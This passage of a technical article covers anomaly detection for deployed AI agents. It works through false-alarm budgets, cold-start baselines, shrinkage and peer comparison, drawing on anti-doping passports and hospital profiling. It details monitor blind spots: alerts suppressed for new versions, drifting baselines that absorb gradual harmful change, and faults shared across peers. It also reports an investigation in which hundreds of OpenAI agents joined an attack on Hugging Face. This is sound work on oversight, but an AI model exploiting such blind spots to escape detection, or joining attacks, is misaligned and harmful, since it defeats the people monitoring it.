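The task with smaller faults doesn't always get more of the budget. If faults on task A added only 0.5σ, extra alarms there would catch so few of them that the best rates would be about 0.8% for A and 1.2% for B.

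Cai and Sun reach a similar conclusion in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses* for a team that limits the share of its alarms that are false. They show that the team misses fewer anomalies if it ranks all cases together, using what is known about each group, and lets the limit vary by group than if it runs either a pooled analysis or separate analyses with equal limits.

### Unequal frequency and harm

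Differences in how often faults occur can matter more than differences in their size. Suppose faults raise the anomaly score by 3σ on both tasks but are nine times as common on task A. A false-alarm rate of 1% on each task catches 75% of the faults on each. If the average rate stays at 1%, the split that catches the most faults overall is about 1.8% for A and 0.2% for B. This raises the total caught from 75% to 79%, but detection on task B falls to 56%.

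That may be a bad trade-off if task B moves money. If a missed fault on B does nine times as much harm, the harm exactly offsets the lower frequency, and equal rates are best again. In general, the builder should multiply the likelihood ratio by the frequency of faults on the task and the harm of missing one, divide by the harm of a false alarm there, and apply one cut-off to the result. The amount of traffic doesn't matter, because a busier task has proportionally more faults and more false alarms.

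A false alarm that stops a payment is more disruptive than one that stops a draft. Ding and colleagues tested weights that reflect such differences on their plant photographs, where leaving the correct species off the list of candidates corresponds to a false alarm. They gave 33 at-risk species up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. The lists then included those species more often but were slightly longer, and the results for other species did not noticeably change.

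### When nobody knows what the faults look like

All these calculations require knowing the size and frequency of faults, but builders often choose anomaly detection because they don't know what faults to expect. A wrong guess can reduce detection more than a correct one improves it. If the builder of the two-task detector sets the rates at 1.5% and 0.5% but the larger faults turn out to be on task A, the detector catches 62.3% on average, about 4 points less than with equal rates. A correct guess would have gained only 1.5 points. Unequal rates therefore catch more faults on average only if the builder is right about which task has the larger faults at least 72% of the time. Equal rates are the best choice for a builder who has no idea which task that is.

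Equal rates are also easier to set and check, because both steps need only normal runs. Unequal rates require more data for some tasks. A threshold for a 0.5% rate needs at least 199 calibration runs, about twice as many as one for a 1% rate.

But equal false alarm rates don't give equal protection. With rates of 1%, the detector in the example catches 95% of the faults on task B and 37% on task A, so an attacker who can choose between them will choose A. To make A as safe as the false alarm budget allows, the builder would have to use almost all of the budget on A, with a false alarm rate of about 2% there and practically none on B. The detector would then catch 48% of the faults on each task, down from an average of 66%.

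## Agents, versions and tasks with no history

Separate averages and thresholds both need recorded runs, and a new agent has none. This problem, called cold start, also affects new tasks, new customers and new versions of existing agents. Developers constantly rewrite agents' prompts, swap their models and give them new tools, while employees may keep the same job for years. Any of these changes to an agent can alter what a normal run looks like. For example, switching from Opus to GPT-5.5 could immediately make runs without tool calls normal, because the two models used tools very differently in the test described earlier.

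According to the documentation of *agentnorm*, the open-source library behind the triage and reporting agents, agent versions change weekly. At that pace, each version would be replaced before it completed the two to four weeks of data collection that AWS recommends.

### Inherit, borrow or stay silent

When an agent's version changes, its earlier runs may no longer describe normal behaviour. The builder can keep using the old baseline, use one from other agents, or suppress alerts until the new version has enough runs of its own.

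An existing baseline is safe to inherit if nothing relevant has changed. ARMO, a cloud security company, attaches its behavioural profiles to a deployed application instead of to each short-lived copy. A new copy runs the same software, so it can use the existing profile immediately. Sharif's draft standard similarly lets an agent carry its signed baseline to a new environment, although different customers or documents there could change its behaviour.

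Whether a new prompt or model should inherit the old version's baseline or borrow one from other agents depends on how much versions usually differ. Let δ be the typical difference between the averages of consecutive versions. If the builder knows the old version's average well, a new version's first run differs from it with variance σ² + δ². A baseline borrowed from other agents gives a variance of σ² + τ², so inheriting is better whenever δ is smaller than τ. The table uses the earlier case, with σ = 1, τ = 2 and a fault that adds 4. It sets each threshold for 1% false alarms on average over version changes or agents.

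| Baseline for the first run of a new version | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Inherited, δ = 0.5 | 89% |
| Inherited, δ = 1 | 69% |
| Inherited, δ = 3 | 14% |
| Borrowed from other agents | 30% |
| None, detector silent | 0% |

The builder has to widen the threshold for the new version. If δ equals σ and the threshold stays at 2.33σ, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%. As new runs arrive, the builder can shrink their average towards the old version's average, giving the old average the same weight as σ²/δ² new runs, or four runs if δ is 0.5σ.

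A builder can estimate δ from past version changes, subtracting run-to-run noise as for τ. The value of δ should probably be different for a corrected typo than for a new model.

### Five detectors and an unseen agent

The *agentnorm* library has five detectors. To test what happens when a monitor ignores cold start, its developer fitted them on one population of runs and applied them to normal runs of a real agent outside that population. The monitor flagged every run.

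| Detector | What it looks for | Normal runs flagged | Remedy for new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | Far more data returned than usual | 0% | Pool |
| Sequence | An unusual order of tool calls | 0% | Pool |
| Scope | Access to another customer's data | 0% | Check permissions |
| New tool | A tool the agent has never used | 100% | Pool |
| Call rate | A very different number of calls | 53.6% | Stay silent |

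The data-volume detector was already hierarchical. It shrank each agent's estimate towards the population's, so an agent with no history started with the population's baseline. The new-tool detector compared each call with a list of tools the agent had used before. An agent with no history had an empty list, so every tool looked new.

The developer fixed this by treating each quantity differently. The library pools data volume, sequences and tool choice, which it treats as comparable across agents. The scope detector needs no history because it checks whether the run had permission to use the data. If the log doesn't show whose data a call touched, the library treats the call as allowed, which avoids a false alarm but can miss a real breach. The call-rate detector raises no alerts for new agents, because the number of calls a triage agent makes is no guide to how many a reporting agent should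 make. With these changes, the monitor flagged none of the normal runs.

The documentation is inconsistent about the sequence detector. It lists sequences among the pooled quantities, but elsewhere describes the detector as switched off for new versions.

The developer used simulated runs of three agents for three customers to measure how many faults the monitor misses by not raising alerts for new versions. For agent versions with a history, the monitor caught 98.7% of runs with three extra copies of ordinary calls, and every run that repeated a call ten times in a row. For new versions, it caught none of these faults in 1,000 runs. A new version that gets stuck in a loop would therefore go unnoticed, even though a bad update is a likely cause of loops.

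Inheriting a baseline could avoid much of this loss, since call rates are usually comparable between two versions of the same agent. Suppose the triage agent's old version averages 3 calls with a σ of 1, and versions typically differ by 2 calls. The threshold for a new version's first run is then 3 + 2.33 × √5, or 8.2 calls, and the stuck run with 12 calls from the first example would still raise an alarm. *agentnorm* cannot do this for call rates, because it keeps a separate baseline for each version of an agent and starts again when the version changes.

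The data-volume detector's lack of false alarms is also weak evidence of its accuracy, because its threshold was so high that it would rarely flag anything, on a new agent or an old one. In the simulation, the threshold was 4.5 standard deviations above average, because a few very large results were normal. Even for agents with a history, the monitor caught only 69.3% of runs in which one result was 100 times its usual size, and 4.8% of runs in which one was ten times its usual size.

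All these figures come from one developer. The tests on real traffic cover one deployment and only tens of runs. If there were 50, a monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of almost 6%. The developer also tested the monitor on 200 artificial attacks, and it caught them all at every setting. The documentation acknowledges that this means the attacks were easy to detect. The cold-start result is still convincing for the new-tool detector, because any detector that compares a newcomer with an empty list must fail in this way.

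### One false alarm budget for five detectors

A monitor with several detectors has more chances to raise a false alarm. If five independent detectors each flag 1% of normal runs, together they flag 4.9% of them (1 − 0.99⁵). *agentnorm* therefore takes one false alarm rate for the whole monitor and divides it by five, so an overall rate of 1% gives each detector a rate of 0.2%.

The total false-alarm rate cannot exceed 1% if each detector stays within its share, and it is lower when several detectors flag the same normal run. In the simulation, the monitor flagged 0.7% of 2,400 normal runs.

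Dividing the budget makes cold start last longer, because a 0.2% threshold requires about 500 calibration runs, five times as many as a 1% threshold. A reporting agent with six runs a week would need more than a year and a half to collect them. An agent with 1,000 runs a week would need half a week, which is half the lifetime of a version that is replaced weekly.

When there are too few calibration runs to keep false alarms within budget, *agentnorm* uses the highest calibration score as the threshold and warns that false alarms will exceed the budget. After 75 runs, a new normal run has a 1 in 76 (1.3%) chance of exceeding the highest score on any one detector. With five detectors, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 6.6%.

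A builder could reduce the number of runs needed by dividing the budget unequally. The scope detector checks permissions, so it should need hardly any of the budget if the permission records are correct. Dividing 1% among the other four detectors would give each 0.25% and reduce the runs needed to 400.

### From population limits to personal limits

Sports authorities have dealt with the cold-start problem on a much larger scale. Anti-doping organisations use the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of an athlete's blood and urine values over time, to look for unnatural changes. It starts with limits from the population and adapts them to the athlete as results accumulate.

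Some sports used to apply the same limits to every athlete. One common limit for men was a haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) of 50%, according to *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024). But about 10.4% of elite male rowers naturally exceed 51%, and an athlete with a naturally low level could dope and stay below the limit.

*From Population- to Subject-Based Limits of T/E Ratio to Detect Testosterone Abuse* (Sottas, Saudan and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of both errors. The test measures the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related hormone that doesn't rise when an athlete takes testosterone. Personal limits identified one doped athlete with a ratio of only 2.1 and cleared another athlete with a natural ratio of 14.2. Any common limit between these values would have missed the first athlete and wrongly flagged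 the second.

*Bayesian detection of abnormal values in longitudinal biomarkers* (Sottas et al., 2007) introduced the method. It is a form of shrinkage that updates the athlete's estimate after each result and includes the remaining uncertainty in the limits for the next result.

*The Athlete Biological Passport* (Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, 2011) shows the record of an elite cyclist tested nine times. The limits for haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, began at 124–172 grams per litre and ended at 121–150. The two-level model reproduces these figures if σ² is half of τ² and the athlete's results average 135. The table gives the intermediate steps.

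| Earlier tests | Estimated average (g/L) | Limits for the next result (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 124–172 |
| 1 | 139 | 121–157 |
| 2 | 138 | 121–154 |
| 4 | 136 | 121–152 |
| 8 | 136 | 121–150 |

A result of 155 would pass in the first two tests but fail from the third onwards. More than half of the total narrowing happens after a single test, because with this ratio the population average has only as much weight as half a test. The lower limit hardly moves, because the estimate falls while the range narrows. The real cyclist's results were less regular than this, and the authorities later convicted him or her of using a form of EPO, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production.

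The model sets a new athlete's starting limits according to sex, age, type of sport and exposure to altitude, among other things. The equivalent for a new agent would be to base its starting limits on agents with the same role, underlying model and tools.

### How well the passport works

In *Application of the Athlete Biological Passport approach*, Equey, Pastor and colleagues (2021) tested whether the method could detect growth hormone use. They estimated the population's values from 15,975 samples of 11,455 elite athletes, then applied the model to 35 amateurs, 27 of whom took the hormone for three weeks. With limits set for 1% false alarms, the main score flagged 20 of the 27 at least once during treatment. It flagged none of the 168 samples from untreated athletes or from before treatment. IGF-1 alone, one of the two substances used in the score, produced three false alarms in the same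 samples.

At every point in the study, the personal limits caught more doping than the existing test, which uses population limits. But the existing test allows only 0.01% false alarms, so its limits are much wider. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making the limits personal.

Equey and colleagues gave each athlete a separate average but assumed the same spread for everyone, as a percentage of that average. They did this so that the limits would not become too narrow for an athlete whose first few results happened to be similar. Only 931 of the elite athletes had three or more tests, so most had too few results to estimate their own spread reliably. The growth-hormone test has since become part of the passport, and the International Testing Agency's guide, *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026), lists it as one of three modules.

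*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which 23 cyclists received EPO and 24 received a placebo, and the evaluators didn't know who had received which. Two specialists each identified 21 of the 23 treated cyclists as suspicious or positive (91.3%). One specialist raised no false alarms and the other raised one (4.2%).

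Heuberger and colleagues did not have access to the official software, so they built a simpler version. It counted the population average as one earlier result and replaced the population's spread with the athlete's own in three steps, relying entirely on the athlete's spread from the fourth test onwards. A spread estimated from so few results is unreliable, as the example with five runs showed. The specialists looked at the whole pattern of results instead of counting values outside the limits, so the detection rate depends on both the limits and human judgement.

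Smaller doses are much harder to detect. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes an experiment by Ashenden and colleagues in which ten athletes took small amounts of EPO twice a week for eight weeks, and the passport detected none of the athletes.

Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, used the official software to analyse monthly samples from ten elite cyclists over a year. Every value stayed within the cyclist's own limits, even though haemoglobin fell after hard training and one cyclist spent 27 days at high altitude. But the researchers had excluded another cyclist because a medical condition changed his blood values, and such changes are a likely cause of false alarms.

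Even a low false alarm rate adds up over many tests. At 1% per test, an athlete tested 43 times has a 35% chance of at least one false alarm on a single measure. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes an athlete with 43 valid samples, two of which had haemoglobin values outside his own limits but well within the population's. One followed a legal blood donation. Because false alarms happen, an unusual value only starts an investigation, and three experts must agree that doping is the likely cause before the case proceeds. Athletes must also report blood donations and stays at altitude, much as a monitoring team needs to know about new prompts and models.

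The athlete passport is harder to apply to agents, because they can get a new version as often as every week. A company with 20 agents also cannot estimate σ and τ as well as an anti-doping agency with thousands of athletes.

### Changes that nobody announces

A version number only helps if it changes whenever the agent does. Sharif's draft requires a signed record of every deployment, so that a sudden shift in behaviour without such a record can raise an alarm. This requirement doesn't cover cases where a provider changes a model but keeps its name.

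*agentnorm* includes a test for that case. The operator saves a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, runs the same prompts again later and compares the style of the answers. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, the test repeatedly swaps the old and new answers to randomly chosen prompts. In a comparison of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with Amazon's Nova Lite, the test detected the difference 46.6% of the time with ten prompts, 96% with 20 and every time with 50. With five prompts it cannot reach the usual 5% significance level, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/16 (0.0625).

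These models came from different companies, so an update to one model might be harder to detect. The test also barely detected when Haiku received its background documents from a different retrieval system, a change that could affect an agent's tool use without affecting its writing style.

### Keeping a baseline up to date

Normal behaviour also changes within a version, for instance when customers start sending longer documents. A baseline that uses only recent runs adapts to such changes faster than one that covers a long period. Sharif recommends a 24-hour window for the short baseline in the draft standard and a 90-day window for the long one.

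If an agent's average rises by 0.02σ a day, the 90-day baseline is 0.9σ too low, because the average run in it is 45 days old. A threshold 2.33σ above that baseline gives a false alarm rate of 7.7% instead of 1%. The 24-hour baseline is only 0.01σ too low, so its false alarm rate hardly changes. However, for an agent that runs once a day, the 24-hour baseline would contain only one run, so the builder should choose the window by the number of runs as well as by time.

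A baseline that updates itself can also absorb a harmful change if the change is gradual enough. Heuberger and colleagues warn of a similar effect in the passport, where an athlete's limits may move with the values they are supposed to check if samples are taken only two weeks apart.

The long baseline is a slower-moving reference. In the example, the two baselines differ by 0.89σ. With 20 runs a day, that is about four times the standard error of the 24-hour average, so the team can detect the drift even if no single run looks unusual. The team can't tell from this difference whether the drift is legitimate. AWS recommends showing anomalies next to deployments, and distinguishing changes in an agent's inputs from changes in how it responds to them. Sharif adds the agent's peer group as a third reference. If all its peers have drifted in the same way, longer documents are a plausible explanation,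 but if only one agent has drifted, the team should look for a cause in that agent.

A rising alarm rate is another sign that a baseline is out of date, but testing for an increase after every run creates false alarms too. *agentnorm*'s developer simulated monitors with a constant alarm rate of 1%. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate, repeated after each of 10,000 runs, wrongly reported an increase at some point in 34.9% of the simulations. A test designed for continuous checking did so in 3.1%.

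The safer test is slower, especially after a long quiet period, because it counts the earlier runs as evidence that nothing has changed. When the alarm rate doubled to 2% after 100 runs, the test typically took another 879 runs to report the increase, and when the rate doubled after 5,000 runs, it took another 2,724. Restarting the test with each new version would shorten this delay, but each restart would add another chance of a false report.

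## Abnormal runs and agents that are abnormal throughout

An agent can be faulty from its first recorded run. Suppose a mistake in the triage agent's instructions makes it attach the customer's whole file to every ticket it passes on. Attaching the file then counts as normal in the agent's own baseline, and the detector will raise an alarm if the agent ever leaves the file out.

A run that differs from the agent's other runs is a run-level anomaly. An agent whose usual behaviour is wrong is an agent-level anomaly. Finding one means comparing the agent with something other than its own history, usually other agents. In the calculations below, agents take the place of tasks, so τ is the spread between agents' averages.

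In the earlier example with σ = 1, τ = 2 and a fault of size 4, the detection rate of a separate baseline falls from 95% to 1%, the same as its false alarm rate, if the agent has always had the fault. With full pooling, the detection rate is still 30%, as long as few agents have the fault.

### Which differences between agents are legitimate

Suppose that σ = 1 and τ = 2, and that an agent's five recorded runs average 4 above the overall average. If all agents should behave alike, only chance should separate the two averages, with a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45. The agent's average is then 8.9 standard errors above the overall average, which is overwhelming evidence of a fault. If the existing spread between agents is legitimate, the standard error is √(τ² + σ²/5), or 2.05, and the same difference is 1.95 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 2.33.

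There are positions in between. In *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, Xia, He and colleagues (2019) let λ be the share of the variance between dialysis centres that the centres can't control. In the notation used here, the standard error becomes √(λτ² + σ²/n).

| Share of between-agent variance accepted as legitimate (λ) | Standard errors above average, 5 runs | Standard errors above average, 500 runs |
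|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 89 |
| 25% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 1.95 | 2.0 |

Unless λ is close to zero, a hundred times as much data hardly changes the conclusion. Xia and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate λ from the data, so it has to come from expert opinion. Either a badly written prompt or a customer with complicated tickets can raise an agent's average by 4, and the averages alone don't show which one did.

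Shrinkage doesn't settle the matter either. The shrunken estimate for this agent is 3.81 above the overall average, which is 8.7 times its remaining error of 0.44. A builder who flags every agent whose shrunken estimate is clearly above average therefore gets almost the same result as one who expects all agents to be alike.

Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of "Unusual" Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, found this practice in several published comparisons of hospitals. They object that once a model accepts differences between hospitals as normal, being above average does not indicate a problem. They recommend either testing whether a hospital is too extreme for the spread between hospitals, which gives the 1.95 above, or estimating the chance that its true rate exceeds an external limit. If the limit for the agent were 3, that chance would be 97%. More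 runs do help with this second question.

They also showed that the choice matters on real data. For *Clostridium difficile* infections at 163 English hospital trusts, differences between trusts accounted for 87% of the variance for a trust of typical size. Many trusts stood out when all were assumed to be alike, and nearly the same trusts stood out when shrunken rates were compared with the average. Hardly any stood out when judged against the spread between trusts, because even a trust with 2.5 times the typical infection rate was within two standard deviations.

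For deaths after heart surgery at 37 New York hospitals, only 17% of the variance lay between hospitals, and the tests that allowed for legitimate differences between hospitals nearly agreed with those that didn't. New York adjusts its figures carefully for how ill each patient was, while the infection figures were adjusted only crudely. A large τ can therefore mean that the comparison leaves out something important, such as the difficulty of the agents' tasks.

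### A hospital that hid itself

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has published comparisons of hospitals on and off since 1986. The first reports marked hospitals with more deaths than expected, and the government suspended the reports in 1994 after heavy criticism. In *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, Normand and Shahian (2007) argue instead for a two-level model that shrinks each hospital's estimated death rate towards the average.

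Their example covers 4,603 heart bypass operations at 13 hospitals in Massachusetts in 2002. Within 30 days, 101 of the patients (2.19%) had died. The smallest programme had 26 patients and no deaths, but a programme of that size with the average death rate would have no deaths 56% of the time, so its record is almost no evidence about the quality of its care.

The difficult case was Hospital 13, where 15 of 419 patients died, compared with about eight expected from their condition before surgery. Its death rate, adjusted for that condition, was about 4.1%. Shrinkage lowered the estimate to 2.58%, with a 95% interval that included the state average, so the model didn't flag the hospital.

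Hospital 13 itself contributed to this result, because an abnormal member increases the estimate of τ, and a larger τ makes that member look more ordinary. When Normand and Shahian left the hospital out, the estimate of τ² fell by about a third, and the probability of a result as bad as Hospital 13's was 1%, compared with 3% with it included. Even 1% is not conclusive, since among 13 normal hospitals there is a 12% chance that at least one will have a result that unlikely.

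With few agents, this effect can make detection impossible. If a builder calculates the mean and standard deviation of m agents' averages, no agent can be more than (m − 1)/√m standard deviations from the mean. For seven agents the limit is 2.27, so a threshold of 2.33 will never flag any of them, however extreme. Leaving out the agent being tested, as Boston and colleagues did with runs, solves the problem if only one agent is faulty, but if two are, each still widens the spread used to judge the other.

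A builder can also fix τ in advance at the largest spread that seems acceptable. Normand and Shahian tried a value at which the odds of dying at a high-mortality hospital were about 1.5 times those at a low-mortality one. With that value, the probability of Hospital 13's result was 2%. Similarly, a builder with two agents that do the same job could decide, before looking at their runs, how much their averages may differ.

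### Small hospitals and the target of shrinkage

The main argument for shrinkage is that it keeps small units from being judged on bad luck. After a British newspaper named the hospitals with the highest and lowest death rates, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) reanalysed the figures for 152 English hospital trusts in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*. Death rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, as we would expect from chance alone. Raw averages likewise vary more among agents with few runs.

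But small hospitals can also perform worse. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined Medicare's later website, Hospital Compare, using records of 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The website's model shrank every hospital's death rate towards the national average, and its estimates for small hospitals were significantly lower than the observed rates. Adding the number of heart attack patients each hospital treated significantly improved the model's predictions.

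George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, extended this using 377,615 heart attack cases. They let the target of shrinkage depend on each hospital's number of patients and other features, such as its nursing staff. They fitted the models to two years of data, and the revised models better predicted the following six months.

The original model classified all 1,116 of the hospitals with the fewest patients as average, while the revised model classified 906 of them as having high mortality. A single small hospital has too few patients to show that a prediction of average mortality is wrong, but small hospitals have enough when their data are combined. A builder can run the same check on agents by comparing the average of the shrunken estimates for all rarely used agents with the average of their actual runs.

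The new classification also has a weakness, because George and colleagues called mortality high if a hospital's 95% interval lay entirely above the national average, the kind of criterion that Jones and Spiegelhalter reject. The 906 hospitals are probably worse than average but not necessarily unusual, and much of the evidence that each one is worse comes from other hospitals of its size.

Suppose that σ = τ = 1, that rarely used agents average 3 above the rest because of a common fault, and that each has one recorded run. The table shows two such agents, one with the fault and one without.

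| Agent's single run | Estimate, shrunk towards all agents | Estimate, shrunk towards rarely used agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 above the overall average (faulty) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Equal to the overall average (sound) | 0 | 1.5 |

Each estimate has a remaining error of 0.71. The overall target makes the faulty agent look half as bad as it is. The narrower target corrects this, but it gives the sound agent a 98% chance of being above average, even though its only run was ordinary. George and colleagues acknowledge that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome the poor results of its peers. They suggest reporting the uncertainty and adding features that distinguish good small hospitals from bad ones.

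Choosing what to shrink an agent's estimates towards is also separate from choosing the standard for judging the agent. A builder who shrinks the estimates for rarely used agents towards their group's average should still compare the results with all agents or with an outside limit, because a group of faulty agents would look normal if compared only with one another.

*Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, 2020) reports that a white paper commissioned by Medicare's administrators and a committee of statistical societies later recommended that developers consider such targets.

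### Large dialysis centres and the empirical null

A test that assumes all agents are alike allows for chance, so it doesn't penalise agents with few runs for bad luck. But it flags too many of those with a lot of runs, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. With σ = 1, τ = 0.3 and a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, this test flags 2.7% of sound agents with five runs and 37% of those with 500.

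Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in deaths at 6,363 US dialysis centres between 2012 and 2015. A test for equality that should have flagged 5% of the centres flagged 12.1%. They propose an alternative, based on Bradley Efron's empirical null, that estimates the spread of ordinary units' scores from the data.

1. Calculate how many standard errors each agent's average is from the overall average, as if all agents should be alike.
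2. Fit a bell curve to the middle of these scores only, so that a few extreme agents can't widen it.
3. Flag the agents that are far out on this fitted curve.

In the example with σ = 1, τ = 2 and five runs per agent, the scores have a spread of √(1 + 5 × 4), or 4.6. The agent with a score of 8.9 is 1.95 spreads from the centre, the same as when all differences between agents count as legitimate.

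The spread of the scores grows with the number of patients, so Xia and colleagues fit the spread separately for groups of centres with similar numbers of patients, then draw a smooth line through the results. Earlier versions, including one by Kalbfleisch and Wolfe in 2013, divided the centres into a few size groups without this smoothing, so whether a centre near a boundary was flagged could depend on where the boundary lay.

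| Size of dialysis centre | Flagged if all should be alike | Flagged with the smoothed empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Medium | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Large | 14.0% | 5.8% |

The second method treats centres of different sizes more equally, but nobody knows which centres gave poor care. The centres it no longer flags may have been flagged wrongly before, or they may have had real failings that the method misses because it treats the ordinary spread between centres as acceptable.

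The empirical null's resistance to extreme units is easier to demonstrate. Xia and colleagues simulated 3,000 providers, 5% of which were four times τ above or below the average. These outliers raised the apparent variance between providers by 75%, which made the conventional estimate of τ too large. The conventional test therefore missed more bad providers than the empirical null, which did almost as well as a test given the true spreads. *Composite Scores for Transplant Center Evaluation* (2022) applies an empirical-null method to combined scores for transplant centres.

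Few companies have enough agents for this. Xia and colleagues recommend 50 to 300 providers in each size group, and they assume that the middle of the distribution follows a bell curve. With 20 agents, it is more realistic to use a cruder method, such as Jones and Spiegelhalter's suggestion of moving the most extreme averages closer to the rest before estimating τ.

Whether to shrink the averages matters less for this kind of test than the dispute makes it seem. Jones and Spiegelhalter show that a raw average and its shrunken version are the same number of standard errors from the overall average, provided each is measured with the standard error appropriate for finding outliers. This is because shrinkage reduces the distance from the overall average and the standard error by the same factor.

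The adjustment for difficulty can matter more. Xia and colleagues cite Kalbfleisch and Wolfe's warning that the usual shrinkage models can misjudge the effect of patients' characteristics if worse providers also have sicker patients. Suppose hard tickets need 2 extra tool calls and a fault adds 4. Half the agents are faulty, and 80% of their tickets are hard, compared with 20% for the sound agents. Comparing all hard tickets with all easy ones suggests that difficulty adds 4.4 calls, because this difference includes part of the fault's effect. After adjustment, the fault appears to add only about 2.6 calls. The usual shrinkage models make a smaller version of this error, but comparing hard and easy tickets within each agent avoids it.

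Normand and Shahian add that an adjustment must not include anything that poor care can cause, such as pneumonia after surgery. They also warn that a surgeon who expects a bad outcome may add a trivial procedure to an operation, which moves it into a category that isn't publicly reported.

Patients don't end up at hospitals at random, so nobody can be sure that Medicare's adjustment has made hospitals comparable. But a company can assign tickets at random to agents that do the same job, so that lasting differences between the agents' averages come from the agents themselves. Some of these differences may still be harmless, such as a tendency to run several small searches instead of one large one.

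### Faults that the peers share

All these comparisons assume that most of the peers are sound. That is reasonable for hospitals with different staff, but agents may be copies of one model with nearly the same instructions. A fault in the model can then affect all of them, and no comparison within the group will reveal it.

The table shows what happens as a fault spreads to more agents. Sound agents have τ = 0.5, the fault adds 4 to an agent's average, and each agent has so many runs that chance hardly affects its average. The builder uses the ordinary average and standard deviation of all the agents.

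| Share of agents with the fault | Typical faulty agent, in standard deviations from the average | Typical sound agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3.8 | −0.2 |
| 10% | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| 20% | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| 60% | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| 100% | 0 | – |

With a threshold of 2.33, the typical faulty agent goes undetected when about one agent in seven or more has the fault. Methods that ignore extreme values, such as the empirical null, still work when a larger share of agents is faulty, but they too must fail when most are. If 60% of agents are faulty, for example, the sound agents look unusual.

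Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One internal model accounted for most of the activity. In a baseline built from all the agents, joining the attack would have been the usual behaviour.

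Detecting a shared fault requires a reference from outside the group. Comparison with runs from before a change of model will reveal a fault that the change introduced, but not one that the old model already had. Agents built on another company's model are less likely to have the same fault, but they also differ in harmless ways, such as how often they use tools. These differences increase τ, which hides smaller faults. Fixed limits, such as a ban on contacting systems outside the task, work even if every agent breaks them. However, somebody has to think of each limit in advance, which anomaly detection was meant to avoid.
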